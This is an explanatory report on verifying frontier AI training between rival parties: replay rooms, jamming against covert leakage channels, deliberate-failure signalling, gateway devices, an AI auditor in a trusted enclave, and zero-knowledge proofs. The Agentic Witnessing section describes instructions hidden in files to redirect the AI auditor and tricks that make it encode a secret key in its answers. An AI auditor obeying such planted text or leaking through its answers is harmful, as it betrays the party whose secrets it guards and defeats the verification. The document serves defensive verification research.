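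Subtraction at that level would not reach the target on its own. If the sensor detects only signals at least as strong as the noise left after subtraction, a spy could transmit undetected at about 39 decibels below the jamming. At that strength, a one-gigahertz band carries about 180 kilobits per second. Better sensors or shielding would have to provide the remaining 23 decibels.

The survey's formula counts the full amount by which the enclosure weakens the signal, but the example design places the jammer inside the same enclosure, so the metal also weakens the jamming noise that reaches a receiver outside. The enclosure therefore helps only once it weakens the signal to below the natural radio noise outside, and its decibels can't simply be added to those from jamming.

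According to the survey, jamming with subtraction should cut the capacity of each power cable to tens of bits per second. Cankaya lists a hardware demonstration of the method as an open task that electrical engineers could do with ordinary components.

### Sensors and inspections

Inspectors can defeat a hidden transmitter by finding it before it is used. The simplest inspection is to switch on a jammer inside the enclosure and measure how much of its signal escapes. Opening a server can reveal parts that have no legitimate use there, such as an ultrasonic transducer, and X-rays can show differences from a reference design. A laboratory that takes a server apart completely should find still more, but the survey leaves open whether this would be enough against a state that had tampered with the supply chain.

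Chips are the hardest parts to inspect. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, a working paper by Cankaya, cites an experiment in which researchers hid a malicious change in a chip by altering only the impurities that control its transistors. The change added no parts and left the layout intact, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. A reader replied in the paper's online discussion that statistical tests on the chip's output would have exposed that particular change.

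In the paper, Cankaya assumes that a good chance of detection will deter a cheat who must never be caught. Two other readers objected that frequent false alarms could teach inspectors to dismiss real ones. They were referring to AI programs that screen records for forbidden work, but a radio sensor that often reacts to harmless interference would have the same problem.

### What the defences would cost

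The survey estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, adding about 0.1% to 0.5% to the cost of the racks at $4 million each. Power filters probably account for much of the total and are the main reason the range is so wide. Manufacturers currently build them to order, mostly by hand, but the estimate is based on mass production. The lower figure is the total cost of the main components, doubled to cover assembly and testing.

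The estimate covers only parts, so guards and inspections would cost extra. Taking ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. If one rack in ten contained a transmitter, a random sample of ten racks would still miss every transmitter about 35% of the time.

A replay room is much cheaper to protect than a data centre because it is small. Cankaya suggests that it might need only three racks, which would cost $12 million at the survey's price. Even at ten times the survey's highest percentage, the defences would cost about $600,000. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, and the Prover could afford to inspect every rack instead of a sample.

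### What changes in a replay room

According to the survey, a few kilobits per second is tolerable because a Prover doing secret work would need to move much more data than that. Separate machines training a model together constantly exchange large updates, and even sending out a finished model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years at five kilobits per second.

Cankaya writes that there is "practically no tolerance for leakage to the verifier" in a replay room, where fewer than ten bits can matter. Limiting leakage through a one-gigahertz band to ten bits over an hour-long replay would require a signal about 117 decibels below the noise. That is 55 decibels stricter than the survey's example, and it covers only one of the leakage routes in the table.

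At the survey's ratio, three racks would have 24 power cables. Even if jamming limited each cable to 20 bits per second, together they could carry the ten-kilobyte recipe in under three minutes. TRIS, the warhead inspection device, avoided the mains by running on a battery, but a rack of AI chips uses far more power. Cankaya lists a secure power supply for the replay room among the unsolved problems.

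Deterrence is also weaker, because a Verifier caught with a transmitter would face political consequences, but the Prover couldn't get its training recipe back. The survey contrasts its problem with the traditional one of guarding a secret, where the defender can fail through a single mistake. Cankaya also notes that an attacker can rehearse on a copy of the equipment and use only the methods that proved reliable.

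The Prover does have one advantage over the Verifier in the survey, which has to protect its monitors in a building that its opponent owns. The Prover owns the building that houses the replay room, so it can add as much shielding and jamming as it likes, provided the jamming doesn't disturb the calculation. If the Prover also supplies the replay machine, the enclosure only has to contain accidental emissions.

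### The dispute over an acceptable leakage rate

Proposals that tolerate some leakage mostly concern a Prover's hidden work. For example, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes isolating the Prover's computers and limiting, but not eliminating, output that the declared work doesn't explain.

A Prover worried only about theft of its weights could accept a similar limit in a replay room. At one kilobit per second, stealing the trillion-parameter model would take 250 years, and still about 16 years if the Verifier could compress it to a sixteenth of its size.

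Short secrets, such as cryptographic keys, can still leak quickly at the same rate. *BeatCoin* (2018), a study of cryptocurrency wallets on isolated computers, estimates that the power-line attack could leak a private key in seconds or minutes. In a replay room, a Verifier that already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key to read them. A key is typically 256 bits long and would take about a quarter of a second to send at one kilobit per second. This is a good reason for Cankaya's rule that confidential data must not leave the Prover's facility even in encrypted form.

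Other proposals would make much of this information public. *Total research transparency would be nice*, published by Planned Obsolescence, describes Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to jointly regulate frontier AI development. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that one of the plan's founding principles is "total research transparency", instead of companies hoarding their secrets. If developers had already published their training methods, a leaked recipe would do little harm, and a limit of one kilobit per second would seem far more reasonable. Customer records and encryption keys would still need a much stricter limit.

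## Engineering designs that restrict what the verdict can carry

Even a well-shielded replay room has to send the Verifier a verdict, and a dishonest machine inside could hide stolen information in that message. Cankaya's 2026 reference design is a detailed proposal for preventing this, though it has not yet been built. It requires computers chosen by different parties to agree on a short answer before that answer can leave the room. A machine supplied by the Verifier could still signal by failing on purpose. In the running example, this could leak about ten bits per audit or more than 100, depending on the rules for handling failures.

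### From challenge to verdict

For a training segment, a challenge would go through these steps:

1. The Verifier sends the room the hash of the record it wants to check, over a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The Prover taps the fibre to make sure that no light comes back.
2. The Prover loads the matching records and the details needed to repeat the computation. Splitters copy everything to the clusters trusted by the Prover, the Verifier and a third party.
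3. Each cluster checks the records against the commitments, repeats the computation and runs any agreed test for compliance.
4. The clusters compare their answers inside the room. If they all agree, the answer can leave.
5. A cleaning device re-sends the answer, and a splitter delivers it to both parties.

If the segment passes, the room may return only the hashes that the Verifier sent in, so the Verifier learns nothing except that it passed. If the segment breaks a rule, the room could identify the suspicious records by their hashes. A missing record, or one that doesn't match its hash, counts as a failure by the Prover. If the replayed result differs from the recorded one, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and an investigation has to find out which.

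The comparison protects the Prover because the Verifier's cluster can send only what the Prover's own cluster has also calculated. It works best with very short answers. Under a tolerance test, clusters with different chips might disagree about a segment whose error is close to the threshold, and the room would then release nothing. Exact matching avoids these borderline cases.

Cankaya's closest precedent is TrustGuard, a small device that checks a processor's work before releasing any output. Its developers tested it in simulation and built a prototype on a reprogrammable chip. The device's logic took 3,543 lines of code, few enough to make a formal proof of correctness realistic.

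### Cleaning the signal

A machine can send the correct bits and still hide extra information in the signal, for example by slightly varying its laser's wavelength or timing. To remove these variations, the Prover's device in the reference design converts the incoming light into electrical bits and sends those bits again with its own laser.

The device can also control when it sends answers. Cankaya suggests sending them in batches or after random delays. A fixed schedule is safer, because someone who sees enough answers may be able to average out random delays.

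The Prover's device could change "failed" to "passed", so a second splitter returns a copy of the cleaned signal to the Verifier's machine in the room, which compares the copy with what it sent. Both sides can inspect the splitters, since the simplest kind consists of glass fibres fused together.

If the Verifier's machine finds a changed verdict, it needs a way to raise an alarm. Cankaya leaves open how to secure the alarm channel. The alarm would also be another output, so any false alarms would have to count towards the leakage budget.

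A digital signature on the verdict would let the Verifier detect a change without an alarm. But many signature methods use a random number, and a machine rigged to leak data could encode it in that number. To prevent this, the parties would need a method that allows only one valid signature for each message. Cankaya's network monitors leave out timestamps for a similar reason. Nobody can check a timestamp's last digits, so a machine could hide data in them.

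### Replay machines that never learn the claimed result

Three clusters give little protection if they all have the same flaw, and few companies make chips fast enough to repeat AI training. Cankaya proposes dividing each cluster into a small "instructor" and a fast "executor". The instructor sends the executor the starting weights and data, but not the recorded end state. The executor does the heavy computing and returns its result, which the instructor compares with the record.

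Keeping the recorded result from the executor protects the Verifier, because the executor can't copy a result it doesn't know. With exact matching, the recorded end state doesn't have to enter the room, because the instructor only needs to hash the executor's result and compare the hash with the commitment.

In training, the end state of one segment is the starting state of the next, so an executor that replays segment 41 before segment 40 already has the result claimed for segment 40. The room can avoid this by replaying neighbouring segments in order.

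Blinding does not hide the weights from the executor, so it does little for the Prover directly. It helps indirectly because the Prover could supply the fast machine. The instructor would then be the only Verifier-made device in that cluster, though it would still handle every weight.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the Prover's executor might have hidden storage. If the Prover declared one dataset but secretly trained on another, an executor with a copy of the secret dataset could use it in place of the declared one and reach the recorded result. At 18 bits per token, a trillion tokens take up about 2.25 terabytes, which fits on one drive.

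As a possible remedy for hidden storage, Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data and then testing whether the machine still holds it. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips and hours for their drives. The Verifier could instead supply its own executor, but then the Prover would again have to worry about covert channels.

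### Failing on purpose

If all the clusters must agree, any one of them can block the verdict. If the Verifier's machine deliberately returns a wrong result, no verdict leaves the room, and the Verifier can see that it is missing. Cankaya credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Yen and Joye and counts each such failure as one bit of leaked information.

A failure can carry more than one bit if the Verifier also sees which segment produced no result. If at most one of 1,000 segments fails, the position of the failure can carry about ten bits. Cankaya and colleagues make a similar calculation for a Prover that fakes failures to smuggle data out of its own data centre. The Prover could send about 13 bits by breaking off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens at a chosen point.

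A fault budget limits how many failures the Verifier's machine may cause before they trigger an investigation. If the limit is F failures in 1,000 replays, the machine can send at most

log₂ [C(1000, 0) + C(1000, 1) + … + C(1000, F)] bits,

where C(1000, i) is the number of ways to choose which i segments fail. The table also shows how often an honest machine would exceed the limit by accident.

| Failures allowed per audit | Most information if the Verifier sees which segments failed | Most information if it sees only the number | Honest audits over the limit, if 1% of replays fail | Honest audits over the limit, if one in 100,000 fails |
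|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 1 bit | 99.95% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 27 bits | 2 bits | 99% | Almost none |
| 10 | 78 bits | 3.5 bits | 42% | Almost none |
| 20 | 138 bits | 4.4 bits | Under 0.2% | Almost none |

If 1% of honest replays fail, the limit has to be about 20 failures, and the machine could leak all thirty training settings (about 100 bits) in one audit. If exact matching lowers that rate to one in 100,000, a limit of one failure is enough and the leak is at most ten bits.

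Hardware faults alone should affect far fewer than 1% of replays. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a replay cluster of 200 chips would fail about once every ten days. Meta's figure covers interruptions it noticed, so it may miss errors that silently change a result.

### Retries and investigations

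Retrying failed segments inside the room would allow a much smaller budget. If 1% of replays fail at random, one segment in 10,000 fails twice in a row. About 0.5% of honest audits would then exceed a limit of one reported failure, and the maximum leak would fall from 138 bits to 10. The Verifier must not learn how many attempts each segment needed, so the room would have to release its answers at a fixed time. The Prover should see every failed attempt, because a machine that often needs a second try is suspect.

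Retries don't help when a segment will fail every time, for example because the Prover recorded the wrong driver version. They also can't stop a machine from failing twice if it was set up to do so, although those failures would count towards the limit.

The room could also accept a verdict when two of the three clusters agree. The Verifier's machine could then no longer block a verdict on its own, which would close this channel unless a second machine also took part. But a Prover that had corrupted the third party's machine could get a false pass even if the Verifier's machine disagreed. Requiring all three to agree therefore protects the Verifier more and the Prover less.

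Ten audits at ten bits each could still leak the thirty settings, so the fault budget should cover all audits of the same model.

Investigating a failure can reveal far more than the failure itself. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps that ends with a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating, but leaves the details open. One cautious approach would be to rerun the failed segment on spare machines and reveal which segment it was only if it fails again. If the cause is still unclear, experts trusted by the Prover could examine the detailed errors inside the room and release one of a few agreed explanations. Choosing from eight explanations would reveal at most three bits, far less than an error log.

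Taking the suspect machine apart might show whether the Verifier built it to fail, but by then the Verifier has already received the bits.

### The Secure Gateway Device

A dishonest Prover could prepare false commitments for the Verifier to check, so the Secure Gateway Device, designed by Cankaya and colleagues, would record hashes of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It would also apply the same splitting and re-sending methods to the whole data centre, mainly to stop the Prover from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work.

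The device overwrites the fields in each network packet that could hold hidden data, then sends the packets on a fixed schedule. Some of these fields must be unpredictable for security reasons, so neither side can choose them. Each side's random-number generator commits to a value before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two values. The result is random if at least one of the values is random.

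Only hashes go to the Verifier, but a hash can reveal a short record. If each packet contained one token (a word or part of a word) of a chatbot's answer in a standard wrapper, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together.

Guessing could also expose a training recipe. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with a specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second, the rate of Bitcoin-mining hardware. If the attacker knew everything in a settings file except 20 settings with ten plausible values each, they could try every combination in less than six days. With 30 unknown settings, they would need about 160 million years. Random padding in the file prevents the attack.

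The Prover's main worry is that the Verifier's hashing chip reads the data centre's traffic before encryption. The Prover can recompute every hash and would notice a false one, but if it checks a copy taken by a splitter, it sees the false hash only as it leaves. One false hash can carry 256 bits, enough for an encryption key. The hashes already pass through a re-timing device that the Prover controls, so that device could hold each batch until the Prover has checked it.

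Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in software but have not built it. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built packet-cleaning devices that work at the higher speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

### Agentic Witnessing

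Some questions about a training run are hard to settle by replay, such as whether the code does what the developer says. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes giving the private files to an AI auditor that may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The auditor runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, such as an Intel SGX enclave. The Verifier chooses the questions but never sees the auditor's reasoning.

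Each answer is one of four options, so it carries at most two bits, and the answers in a session limited to 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits. A simple filter blocks any other answer, so a Verifier can't trick the auditor into quoting a file. Rowstron suggested making every answer take the same time, for instance 20 minutes, but did not implement this.

Eighty bits per session is too much to protect small secrets. Rowstron describes a Verifier who asks for a secret key one bit at a time. If the Verifier could also get the auditor to use "unsure" and "error" as code words, four sessions would reveal a 256-bit key and two would reveal the thirty training settings. The Prover would have to limit the total number of sessions and could reject questions about individual values.

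Rowstron tested a prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers. The auditor answered two basic questions about each paper, including whether the code implemented it. When the auditor had the right code, all but five answers were the expected "yes", and those five seemed correct when a person checked them. When each paper came with the wrong code, the auditor always answered "no" to both questions. Eighteen answers to more subjective questions about the code changed between the two rounds, although the code was the same.

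These results tell us more about the prototype's accuracy than its secrecy, because the test computer had no trusted execution environment and the prototype only simulated one. The prototype also sent the files it read to Google's Gemini model over the internet, which no Prover in an arms-control agreement could accept. A smaller model could run inside the trusted execution environment, but Rowstron expects it to be less capable.

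A dishonest Prover could also hide instructions to the auditor in its files. Rowstron concedes that this may work, but points out that the attack would leave permanent evidence, because the files are fixed before the audit and both the Prover and the auditor sign a record of what the auditor read. This evidence may be enough between companies that can go to court. But only the Prover holds the key to the detailed record, and a rival government would have no obvious way to make the Prover open it.

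### Limits the Verifier can check from outside

In Prover-trusted replay, the Verifier usually can't tell which program ran. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026), Reuter and colleagues propose that the Verifier instead check that the work divides into small, independent pieces. Answering users' requests can be divided this way, but Reuter and colleagues argue that training a frontier model can't.

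In the running example, a request of a million tokens takes up about 2.2 megabytes, and the machine can answer it with the same fixed model it uses for every other request. But a training step needs the latest weights, which take up a terabyte, about 450,000 times as much. If every piece of work has to be reproducible from a small input, a fixed model and a limited amount of computing, the changing weights cannot be carried from one step to the next.

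The Verifier would need to know the sizes of the inputs and outputs and whether the replay matched, but not the program or the weights, so very little would leak. Reuter and colleagues argue that even a training method designed to evade the test would fail it.

However, this approach can't confirm that a training run was declared honestly, because any large training run fails the test by design. It could still reduce the amount of training that needs a replay. A country might use it for the many data centres that only run finished models, and build replay rooms only at the few sites where it trains new ones.

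*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes two other ways to divide control. In one, the Prover's machine repeats the work in an enclosure controlled by the Verifier, who could hide sensors in the walls. In the other, which is closer to the reference design, the Verifier's machine works in an enclosure that the Prover controls.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would make the replay room unnecessary. Cankaya treats such proofs as a second option in case the computing they require falls far enough. With an existing system, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model, each covering one pass of 2,048 tokens. Cankaya extrapolates that a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long per proof.

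That may be practical for spot checks on a finished model, but not for training. A training update on four million tokens needs nearly 2,000 passes of the size tested, and calculating the gradients roughly triples the work. By this extrapolation, proving one update of a model about the size of the running example would take one chip about 540 days. Proving one update from each of the 1,000 segments would take 100,000 chips more than five days.

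*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes a design that requires less computation. During training, the Prover publishes hashes of selected intermediate results. When the Verifier challenges a step, the Prover repeats it on its own chips and proves that a random sample of the numbers is correct. With a sample of 4,605, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the numbers is about one in 10²⁰.

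The new design would check the chip's actual rounding, whereas earlier systems converted the model's arithmetic into a form that only approximates the chip's calculations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly because training must be exactly repeatable. Baker and colleagues earlier estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would add around 500,000 times the cost of training.

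These are estimates for a system that doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has demonstrated this, although they cite systems that proved training steps in approximate arithmetic. The first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both common in frontier training.

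The proof would hide the weights, the data and the details of the architecture, but the Verifier could still work out the number of layers from the published hashes and estimate the model's size. It would also see any limits the Prover had declared, such as the maximum number of training steps. If the Prover published the hashes live, their timing would reveal how long each step took, so publishing them in batches would be safer.

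A greater concern is that the design's most secure version brings back the Verifier's hardware. To stop the Prover from inventing a run, an auditor would install its own device on the cables between the Prover's machines. In one common way of dividing up training, the machines repeatedly send each other pieces of the weights, so the whole model could pass through that device. Because the device is supposed to release only hashes that the Prover can recompute, the Prover could protect itself with the splitters and re-sending used in the Secure Gateway Device. The alternative is network cards that sign their own records, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider weaker against a well-resourced attacker.

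The proof takes up about 200 kilobytes, enough to hold 20 copies of the training recipe. An honestly generated proof reveals nothing about the recipe, but a machine with tampered chips could hide data in the proof's random values. To prevent a leak, the Prover could keep the proof inside the room and let a small device that the Verifier trusts check it. The device would never handle the weights or the training data, and only a pass or fail would leave the room.
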